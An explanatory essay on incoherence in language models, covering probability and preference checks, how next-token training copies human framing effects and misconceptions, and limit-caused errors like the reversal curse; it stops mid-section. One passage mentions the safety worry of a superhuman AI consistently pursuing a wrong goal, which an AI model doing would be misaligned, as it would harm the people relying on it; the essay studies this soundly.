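# Incoherence that language models copy from human text and incoherence that comes from their own limits

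## What counts as incoherence and how a language model is made

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text and answers questions by generating it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When someone asks a model several related questions, it often gives answers that cannot all be right, or makes choices that no single set of preferences would produce. Researchers call this incoherence. People are incoherent too, and psychologists have documented their inconsistencies for half a century. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their incoherence could be copied from people or come from their own limits.

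Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models a table of 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians had charged some of the batteries slowly and some fast, and the table listed how many kept more than 80% of their capacity. Potash asked how likely a battery picked at random would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered 0.6735. In separate conversations, it correctly gave the two lines' shares of the batteries (0.54 and 0.46) and the success rate of slow charging within each line (110 of 139, and 22 of 57). Those answers together imply a probability of 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605, which contradicts its first answer.

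The figure 0.6735 is the raw success rate among the batteries that happened to get the slow charge (132 of 196). It is too high because most of those batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked better. GLM 5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, made the same mistake on the matching question about fast charging.

There are two possible explanations. People often mistake a raw rate in a table for the effect of a treatment, and a model that learns to predict their writing may learn the same mistake. *Copied incoherence* is inconsistency that a model shows because its human-written data contain it. Alternatively, the right answer takes several steps, and a model with limited size and limited computation per answer may use a shorter, wrong method. *Limit-caused incoherence* is inconsistency that arises because the model's size, computation per answer or random sampling prevents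 it from doing better, whatever its data. DeepSeek V4-Pro did more working per answer on average than any other model in Potash's test. This is slight evidence against a simple shortage of computation, but an average over many questions is weak evidence about a single mistake.

### Two checks for coherence

A set of answers or choices is coherent when it satisfies rules such as the laws of probability or the rule that preferences must not be circular.

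The simplest probability check uses an event and its negation. Exactly one of them happens, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7 and the chance of no rain at 0.6, which add up to 1.3. Someone who took these numbers as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it stays dry. Only one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 30 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

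Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit, per unit staked, that a bettor could lock in against a model's stated probabilities. A profit of zero would mean the probabilities are coherent. In one case, a model gave a 0.4000 chance that a stock's next-day return would fall between −1 and 0 (in units of its recent standard deviation), a 0.3833 chance that it would fall between 0 and 1, and a 0.8167 chance that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each of the two narrower bets and sells a third of a unit of the wider one makes 0.011 on every possible outcome.

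How incoherent answers are depends on who gives them and how they are collected. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of statements and their negations. When they read the probabilities off the first word of its reply, the sum for each pair differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 pairs the model leaned towards "no" for both the statement and its negation. When the model wrote its probabilities out, the average difference fell to 0.122. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged, in an earlier study, who would win various states in the 2020 presidential election. The sum of people's probabilities for Trump and for Biden winning the same state differed from 1 by 0.248 on average. For GPT-5 the difference was 0.00004,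 but it could see its seven most recent answers and so had the chance to match them. GPT-5 did worse on combinations of events. In 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people, it rated "both A and B" as more likely than A alone or than B alone, which is impossible.

Checking whether preferences are coherent requires three options. Suppose a model prefers a holiday in Athens to one in Berlin, Berlin to Cairo, and Cairo to Athens. Starting with a ticket to Athens, it will pay a cent to swap it for Cairo, another to swap Cairo for Berlin, and a third to swap Berlin for Athens. It then has its original ticket and three cents less, and a trader can repeat the swaps. Preferences without such circles are *transitive*. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers to the three pairwise questions are circular, so a model that tossed a coin for each answer would give circular preferences on a quarter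 of triples on average.

Neither check requires knowing the right answer, and a model can pass both and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, a belief that is perfectly coherent but useless.

### How developers make a model

In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers run a very large body of text, mostly written by people, through the model and adjust its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. The model learns p(wₙ₊₁ | w₁:ₙ), the probability of the next word given all the words so far, in the notation of *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024). In practice, the model predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining rewards good prediction whether or not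 the predicted text is consistent.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on smaller, more selective material, such as instructions paired with good answers, or people's choices between two candidate answers. People produce much of this material too, so it is a second place where human inconsistency can enter. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce what scored well. If the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, the reward does not depend on imitating anyone, although the model still starts with what it learned in pretraining.

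A trained model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the *temperature* setting controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the more probable tokens, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, the model says "no" four times in ten at temperature 1, about three times in ten at 0.5, and never at 0. At temperatures above 0, the same model can therefore contradict itself when asked the same question twice. Most reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, as Potash notes, so experimenters have to ask repeatedly and average the results.

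Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out their working before they answer. This working consists of *thinking tokens*, and their number is a rough measure of the computation used per answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) set ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, then counted the tokens the models used, since a model may stop well short of its ceiling. Actual use varies widely between models. In Potash's test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 400 tokens per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 16,900. "More compute" can therefore mean a larger model, a longer training run, or more thinking on each question, and these may affect coherence differently.

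### Human error as a result of scarce computation

One school of psychology attributes people's incoherence to the time and effort that thinking takes. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that the mind uses the strategy that best balances good results against the computation required. Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum make a closely related argument about both brains and machines in *Computational Rationality* (2015). On this view, a person who stops adjusting an estimate early, or judges from a few remembered cases, may be *resource-rational*, meaning that they are doing the best anyone could with the same resources, even if their judgments break a law of probability.

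The Bayesian Sampler, a model of human probability judgment that Zhu and Griffiths apply to language models, expresses this idea as a formula. In the model, a person judging an event of underlying probability θ recalls N cases and counts how often the event occurs. Because N is small, the person combines the count with a prior expectation, which acts like 2β extra cases, with the event occurring in half of them. The average judgment is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β), which is θ shifted towards one half.

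Now take the rule P(A) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B). The left side contains two judgments and so two upward nudges of β/(N + 2β), while the right side contains one. The sides therefore differ by β/(N + 2β) on average, even though the underlying probabilities are perfectly coherent. With β = 1, a person who recalls 8 cases is off by 0.1 and a person who recalls 98 is off by 0.01. (For an event and its negation the nudges cancel and the average sum is exactly 1, so one passed check does not guarantee the others.)

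Imannezhad and colleagues report that one competing model, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory, predicted the election judgments of 1,451 Americans better than the Bayesian Sampler did.

One forecast about AI builds on the resource-rational account, which holds that people are inconsistent because computation is scarce. It predicts that AI systems will be more coherent than people because they will have far more computation, and that they will become more coherent as they grow. This matters to safety researchers because the classic worry about a superhuman system with the wrong goal assumes that the system pursues that goal consistently over a long period, as Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The forecast assumes that machine incoherence comes from the systems' own limits. If much of it is copied from human text, the argument does not hold as it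 stands.

### Where incoherence comes from and whether it averages out

The terms "copied" and "limit-caused" describe where incoherence comes from. Incoherence can also be classified by whether it goes away when someone repeats a question and averages the answers. *Noise* is variation between repeated answers to the same question, and averaging removes it. *Persistent incoherence* remains even when someone asks the question many times or words it in several ways.

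Potash separates persistent incoherence from noise by asking a subset of questions in three wordings. For each question, he averages the gap between the model's direct answer and the answer its other probabilities imply, then corrects for the noise that remains in an average of only three. GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap when first asked, 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6 percentage points for a probability near one half. The persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini but only 0.11 for GLM, which is not distinguishable from zero. Asking again and averaging the answers would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's.

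Repeating a question word for word is a weaker test than rewording it. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of the answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, were identical across five repeats, so averaging them barely improved its coherence. But adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, made its forecasts more incoherent.

Both copied and limit-caused incoherence can be either persistent or noisy. The Bayesian Sampler gives an example of a persistent error caused by limits, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) contains a simple model of noise caused by limits. In that model, a forecaster estimates a probability p by simulating the world n times, and the answers scatter around p with variance p(1 − p)/n.

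| | Persistent | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied** | People tend to rate a vivid combination of events as likelier than one of its parts. A model learns the habit from their writing and repeats it on every asking. | Half the writers on a topic put an event at 30% and half at 60%. At temperature 1 the model gives now one figure, now the other, and its answers for the event and its negation fail to match. |
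| **Limit-caused** | A judge who draws 8 samples and leans on a prior breaks the addition rule by 0.1 on average, however often one asks (the sampler that Zhu and Griffiths describe, with β = 1). | A forecaster with 10 simulations per question scatters around a true 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.14; with 1,000 simulations it is 0.014 (the model in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*). |

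The examples of copied incoherence are constructed. The closest observed case is in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), where several models answered "switch", the famous solution to the Monty Hall puzzle about three doors, to an altered puzzle for which it was wrong. This is similar to copying an inconsistency but not quite the same, because the answer they reused was correct for the original puzzle.

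The word "bias" has two meanings here. In psychology, a *cognitive bias* is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something irrelevant, such as the wording of a choice. *Statistical bias* is the difference between a model's average answer and the correct one, and *variance* is the spread of its answers. If the correct answer is 0.30, a model that always answers 0.40 has statistical bias but no variance, while one that answers 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in turn has variance but no statistical bias. A cognitive bias can produce either. For example, an irrelevant number in the prompt produces statistical bias if it always raises the model's estimate, and variance if it changes from prompt to prompt, raising some estimates and lowering others.

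Hägele and colleagues use the statistical sense. They split a model's error into squared bias plus variance and define "error-incoherence" as the share that is variance. A model that always gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation has an error-incoherence of zero, even though someone could make a Dutch book against it.

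## How predicting human text reproduces human inconsistency

If people answer a set of questions inconsistently, a model that predicts their answers perfectly will be inconsistent in the same way. This follows from the loss function that developers minimize in pretraining.

### What the best predictor does

Take a passage that ends in a question, and suppose that people who continue it write answer x in a fraction p(x) of cases. A model gives that answer the probability q(x). Its *cross-entropy loss*, the quantity that pretraining reduces, is

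L(q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x).

Each time someone writes x, the model incurs a penalty of −ln q(x). The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave x a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave x only 0.1. The loss is the average penalty, and it splits into two parts:

L(q) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

The left-hand sum is the entropy of people's answers. It depends only on how varied those answers are, so no model can reduce it. The right-hand sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human frequencies. It is never negative. Since ln t is at most t − 1, the sum Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)], which is the negative of the divergence, is at most Σ [q(x) − p(x)]. That is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The divergence is zero only when q(x) = p(x) for every answer.

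The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human frequencies. Whether an answer is correct makes no difference to the formula, except through the number of people who write it. The formula also never compares answers to different questions, so a perfect predictor's answers fit together only as well as people's do. (Real models predict one token at a time, but multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer, and the same result holds.)

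### One problem in two wordings

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between a program under which 400 people would die for certain and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

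The two pairs of programs are identical, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The students broke the rule that a preference should not depend on how someone describes the options, which Kahneman and Tversky call *invariance* in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984). Psychologists call this shift in preference a *framing effect*.

A model that predicted these students perfectly would, at temperature 1, choose the certain option 72% of the time under one wording and 22% under the other. Lower temperatures would widen the gap, because they favor the more common answer under each wording.

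| | Certain option, "saved" wording | Certain option, "die" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Perfect predictor, temperature 1 | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Perfect predictor, temperature 0.5 | 86.9% | 7.4% | 79.5 |
| Perfect predictor, temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |

At temperature 0 the model's preference reverses completely with the wording. Lowering the temperature removes the noise and makes the persistent incoherence worse.

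When the model is given the two wordings in separate conversations at temperature 1, its choices contradict each other 62% of the time. In 56% of all pairs the contradiction runs in the *human direction*, the direction in which the wording shifted the students' choices, and in 6% it runs the other way. Repeating the questions and averaging does not remove the inconsistency, because the averages converge to 72% and 22%.

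Pretraining also penalizes a model for being coherent here. Suppose a model ignored the wording and gave the certain option a probability of 0.47 both times, the single value that best fits the two groups. Its average loss would be 0.691 per answer, compared with 0.560 for the model that reproduces the framing effect. Further training on the students' answers would make it less coherent.

This calculation assumes that the training text contains answers like the students'. But the disease problem mostly appears in articles and textbooks that go on to explain the framing effect, so a good predictor that recognizes the problem might continue with the explanation. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that training data include the disease problem, in which case we can learn little from a model's answer about how it would treat an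 unfamiliar choice.

Results from actual models are mixed. *Are AI Decision Models Biased* (2026) reports tests of a model called Jev on the original disease problem and on an edited version. On the original, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 answers to the "saved" wording and in 485 of 500 answers to the "die" wording. On the edited version, it chose the certain option all 1,000 times. A model that copied the students' answers would have taken the gamble in most answers to the "die" wording. Yet the probabilities Jev reported alongside its choices shifted strongly with the wording, so the framing effect was still present but too weak to change which option Jev usually chose.

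Earlier studies also disagree about how closely models' errors resemble people's. *CogBias* (2026) cites two papers from 2024 that found framing effects in language models comparable to people's, sometimes stronger after fine-tuning on instructions. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* cites Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), who found that models' errors on reasoning tasks from psychology varied a great deal and were mostly unlike human ones. The cross-entropy argument describes a perfect predictor, and a real model can fall short of that or move away from it after fine-tuning.

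### Consistent writers, circular majorities

Because the students in the disease problem were assigned to groups at random, the 50-point gap means that at least half of them were inconsistent themselves and would have chosen the certain option under one wording and the gamble under the other. But a perfect predictor of human text can be incoherent even when every writer is coherent.

Suppose three equal groups of writers each rank options A, B and C consistently. The first group prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B.

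| Writers' ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

A group's majority preferences can be circular even when no member's preferences are. For example, two-thirds of writers may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785. At temperature 0, a perfect predictor of these writers gives the majority answer each time, so its preferences are always circular. At temperature 1, it gives the majority answer to each question with probability 2/3. If someone asks the three questions in separate conversations, its preferences are circular when all three answers match the majority (probability 8/27) or all three go against it (1/27), which adds up to one-third of cases. Random answers would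 be circular in only one-quarter of cases.

When the model answers all three questions in one conversation, its preferences are no longer circular, because it is predicting the rest of one writer's answers. After it says that it prefers A to B, only the first and last rankings in the table remain possible, each with probability one half. If it then says that it prefers B to C, only the first ranking remains, and it must choose A over C. If it prefers C to B, only the last remains, and it must choose C over A. This effect may partly explain GPT-5's almost perfect sums in the election study by Imannezhad and colleagues, where the model could see its recent answers.

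Kahneman and Tversky report that the reversal on the disease problem persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Even after rereading both versions, people still wanted to avoid the gamble in one and take it in the other. A model that predicted such people perfectly would contradict itself within a single conversation, even though it could see its earlier answers.

### Common misconceptions and model size

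The cross-entropy argument suggests that models should copy human errors more faithfully as they become better predictors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this on the models of the time with 817 short questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception.

*TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods* distinguishes two reasons why a model might give a false answer. When asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812, although the product is 152,643. People who write out this multiplication rarely make that mistake, so a model that predicted human text better would get it right. This is a *non-imitative* falsehood. An *imitative* falsehood is a false answer that is likely in the training text, so a better predictor gives it more often.

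The results fit this prediction. The human participant gave true answers to 94% of the questions. The best model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, gave true answers to 58%. With the standard prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 did worse than smaller ones.

| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
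| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The smallest model scored well on truthfulness partly because it often failed to address the question. Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" and irrelevant but accurate remarks as true. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did address the question, and the share of answers that were informative but false rose from 58.5% to 79.4%. They had learned more about what people say in reply to such questions, including the superstitions. Evasive answers do not entirely explain why larger models were less truthful. When models had to choose among fixed answers, the largest model in another family, GPT-Neo/J, was 12% less truthful than the smallest.

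Lin and colleagues had also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which made the remaining ones unusually hard for that model. This alone could make truthfulness appear to fall with model size. But they did not use GPT-Neo/J to select questions, and its share of true answers still fell from 43.6% for the smallest version to 26.8% for the largest. Larger versions of GPT-3 also generally did worse on 380 questions that the researchers had not tested on GPT-3 before, although the largest scored slightly better than the next largest.

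Lin and colleagues also tested whether the form of the questions was simply confusing the models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. For example, a question about uses for broomsticks became one about mops. GPT-3 said that broomsticks can be used for flying and mops for cleaning floors. If the form of the questions had caused the errors, models should have made many errors on these *matched controls* too. Instead, in every model family, larger models did better on them than smaller ones.

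Lin and colleagues also paraphrased the questions. The models' scores hardly changed, and GPT-3 answered under both wordings that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds. A misconception copied from human text should survive rewording, while an error caused by odd syntax should often disappear. They conclude that imitation explains a substantial part of the false answers, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out weaknesses related to the questions' meaning.

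These experiments are about false answers, which can be consistent with each other. They are still relevant to copied incoherence because the mechanism is the same. If a model learns to say that broken mirrors bring bad luck because people write it, it can also learn to treat a loss and an equivalent missed gain differently because people do.

The decline with size did not last. By 2022, outside groups had tested several newer models, including InstructGPT (a GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on people's preferences) and an Anthropic model trained to answer as if it had been given a prompt encouraging honesty. Among the larger versions of these models, scores rose with size. Without that training, Anthropic's model got worse with size, as GPT-3 had. This suggests that the improvement came from what developers added to pretraining and not from size alone. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*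 (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that among more recent models, the highest scorers were often the most capable, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some of the scores in between are unreliable. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could choose the right answer 79.6% of the time on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question, because the false options had recognizable features. High scores on that version are therefore weak evidence that a model had stopped copying misconceptions. Evans and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice test in response.

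### Human fallacies in logic problems

Researchers at Oxford have looked for reasoning errors that language models copy from people. Such errors are closer to incoherence than false beliefs are. The researchers used the *erotetic theory of reasoning*, which holds that people treat what they hear as a question with several possible answers, and treat the next piece of information as a reply that settles it.

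*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) gives the example of a hand of cards that contains either an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack. When people then learn that the hand contains an ace, most conclude that it also contains a queen. But it could contain an ace, a king and a jack, and no queen. According to the erotetic account, people ask themselves which of the two situations they are in, take "ace" as the answer, and accept everything in the ace situation, including the queen.

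The same procedure often gives the right result. From "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace", it produces the valid conclusion that there is a king. A model could therefore learn the fallacy from text that contains almost no fallacies, by learning the habit from the many cases where it works and applying it to cases where it fails. Filtering mistakes out of the training data would then leave the habit in place. People could avoid these errors by asking more questions before they settle on an answer, but Koralus and Wang-Maścianica say that this often takes too much effort. If so, the habit that the model copies would be a result of limited human effort.

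The researchers gave three generations of OpenAI models 61 problems from a book on the theory. The problems included valid inferences and classic traps. One trap describes Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, whom people often judge more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The models had to say what followed from the premises and, in separate conversations, whether the conclusion the theory predicts followed.

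| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a human-like fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Endorsed a human-like fallacy | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Produced a correct answer | 56% | 48% | 64% |

The rise in the first row is ten problems, from 11 fallacies to 21. It was statistically significant, while the small changes in the second row were not. GPT-4 also agreed with more correct conclusions than GPT-3 did (72% against 48%), so it reasoned better while making more of the human errors. OpenAI had not disclosed how the three models differed in size, data or fine-tuning, so the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

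The fallacies were also easy to prevent in one model. When Koralus and Wang-Maścianica told GPT-3.5 to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives, it avoided 14 of the 17 fallacies they retested. Telling it to reason step by step prevented only 4. For GPT-3 and GPT-4, the two instructions worked about equally well.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, using new problems that no model could have memorized. A program combined and altered logical premises until the erotetic theory predicted that people would draw an invalid conclusion, and kept 383 of the resulting problems. The researchers then put the problems in unfamiliar settings. In one, an alchemist says that either cosmic dust transmutes and vital mercury bends time, or cosmic dust grants immortality and vital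 mercury affects spirits. The alchemist adds that cosmic dust does grant immortality. The tempting but invalid conclusion is that vital mercury affects spirits.

The study tested 38 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and measured the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy. It measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Models with higher ratings tended to have a larger share of human-like errors, with a rank correlation of 0.360 (p = 0.0265) on a scale from −1 to 1. For the 19 models with an estimate of the computation used in training, the correlation between that estimate and the share of human-like errors was 0.489 (p = 0.0334).

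The models' accuracy showed no relationship with their ability ratings. On average they answered 40.6% of the problems correctly, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. Stronger models also did not commit significantly more human fallacies as a share of all their answers. The makeup of their errors changed modestly with ability, and the ratings account for about 13% of the variation between models in a straight-line fit.

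Richardson and colleagues claim only a correlation and say that their experiments support no particular cause. They mention that stronger models may train on more human reasoning that contains fallacies, or that fine-tuning on human feedback may make models reason alike. The program kept only problems on which the theory predicted a fallacy, so the flat accuracy does not mean that larger models fail to improve at logic in general. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are considerably stronger.

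People fall for the ace-and-queen inference less often if they hear about the ace first, before there is a question for it to answer. Reversing the order of the premises had a similar effect on most of the 38 models. It turned 46% of one GPT-4o version's fallacies into correct answers, and 65% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The theory predicts this order effect in advance, so the effect is more specific evidence of human-like reasoning than a shared wrong answer, but it does not show where the models got the effect.

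### Which writer a predictor copies

So far, the perfect predictor has answered as a random member of the population would, but a model predicts text in context, and the context contains clues about the writer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that someone can predict an error without being prone to it. He compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess their mistakes, and can play that person without being as error-prone herself.

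He also argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. If a web page lists the product of two primes followed by the primes, its writer only had to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Much text also took hours or days to write, and the model has to predict it on the fly. On this view, the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

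This argument weakens the inference from human data to human-like limits. It does not remove the incoherence from the output, since an actress who plays an inconsistent person well gives inconsistent answers. What matters for the output is the mixture of writers that the context suggests:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(writer | prompt) × p(answer | writer, prompt).

Suppose a prompt makes it 90% likely that the writer judges the disease problem by its numbers alone and 10% likely that the writer resembles the 1981 students. The gap between the wordings then shrinks from 50 points to 5. The pseudonymous writer janus calls language models *simulators* for this reason, and the blog Astral Codex Ten has popularized the idea. A simulator can produce text in the manner of many characters, and the prompt affects which one appears. (Yudkowsky rejects the word, because he thinks that predicting someone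 is a different task from simulating them.)

In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues tested how much the character matters. They gave the largest GPT-3 a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who avoids common myths and replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The model's share of true answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%. With a prompt containing answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist, the share was 12.5%. The misconceptions in GPT-3's ordinary answers therefore depended partly on which writer it was predicting.

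But the professor mostly declined to answer the questions on which the ordinary character repeated a myth. Asking for a careful writer cannot give the model competence it lacks. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, and 42% of the professor's answers were still informative but false.

Careful people make these errors too. Tversky and Kahneman observed the reversal on the disease problem among university faculty and physicians as well as students, and in their 1984 paper they described it as equally common among sophisticated and naive respondents. A prompt that asks for an expert's answer would therefore reduce the framing effect only if experts avoid it when they write about such choices, perhaps because they have time to work out that the options are the same.

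Commenters on Yudkowsky's post have objected that an argument about the training task is weak evidence of what a particular model will achieve. A task can reward superhuman prediction even if a limited system never reaches it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly distinguishes the task a system trained on from the way it thinks. Another commenter noted that by 2024 it no longer mattered in practice what a pure text predictor could do, because developers were also training on machine-generated data and using reinforcement learning. When an automatic check sets the reward, a model loses reward for copying a common human mistake.

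## How a model's own limits produce inconsistency

A model could contradict itself even if every text it had learned from were consistent. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, it stores facts in a way that lets it recall them for some questions but not others, it uses some parts of a long prompt better than others, and the effects of random sampling accumulate over a long answer.

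### Too little computation for one token

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. In every layer, the model gathers information from the earlier tokens and transforms it. A step that depends on another step's result has to happen in a later layer, so a model with 40 layers has 40 rounds to work out the first token of its answer, however hard the question is. If the problem needs more rounds than that, the model still outputs whatever its unfinished calculation makes most probable.

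Suppose someone asks a model for 437 × 600, 437 × 12 and 437 × 612 in separate conversations and lets it write only the number. It may get the two easier products right (262,200 and 5,244) and miss the harder one, which takes more steps. The three answers then contradict each other, because the harder product should equal the sum of the other two. This could happen even if the model had never seen a wrong multiplication in training.

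Thinking tokens loosen this limit. Each token the model writes gives it another pass through all its layers, and it can look up an intermediate result in its own text instead of working it out again. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, gave mathematics problems to three small reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average number of thinking tokens per problem rose from 385 to 1,100. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B was more coherent when it wrote out its probabilities than when the researchers read them off its first word. But Ghosal and colleagues doubt that the extra thinking improved their models' reasoning. They think it mainly made the answers more varied, which can raise accuracy by itself.

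### Facts that only some questions reach

A model can learn a fact and fail to recall it when the question is reversed. GPT-4, for example, could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. When they took the pairs it had got right and asked for the celebrity, given the parent, it was right 33% of the time.

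This happens because pretraining stores a fact as a prediction that runs in one direction, whereas a database would store one row and search it by either column. When the text reads "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", training raises the probability of her name after his, but not of his name after hers.

Berglund and colleagues confirmed this with invented facts, which could not have appeared in the models' earlier training. After fine-tuning on a fact in one order, GPT-3 and Llama models gave the correct name no more probability than a random name when the question reversed the order. Larger versions did no better. The models could easily reverse a fact in the prompt, so they could handle the relation and only lacked a way to retrieve it.

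Calling this a shortage of capacity is a little imprecise, since more parameters did not help. The model's own limits are also not the only cause, because the training text determines which direction the model learns. But the model does not copy the inconsistency from anyone, since people who write that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother do not deny that he is her son.

Researchers have since found ways around the problem. Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, which made them much better at reversed questions. Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, and the curse largely disappeared. In the same study, GPT-4o, a standard model, still had the problem and was far better at giving the next line of a famous Chinese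 poem than the previous one. A reasoning model can also list well-known actors and recall each one's mother, turning one backward question into many forward ones. The Tom Cruise example is now a poor test, because articles about the curse give the names in both orders.

### The beginning, middle and end of a prompt

To produce a token, a transformer gives each earlier token a weight and draws most on those with the largest weights. Because the weights add up to 1, giving more weight to one token in a long prompt leaves less for the others. Models often miss information near the middle of a long prompt that they would use if it were at the beginning or end. Shuffling the documents in a prompt can therefore change the answer, even though the question and the evidence are the same.

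People show a similar pattern when recalling a list of words, remembering the beginning (the *primacy effect*) and the end (the *recency effect*) better than the middle. A model might have picked this up from human writing. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, excluded that possibility by training transformers from scratch on 100,000 lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters.

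One group of models learned to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. Another group learned to repeat only the last one to seven words, with the number varying at random, so the last word was always needed and the seventh from the end was needed in one trial in seven. A third group learned both tasks together.

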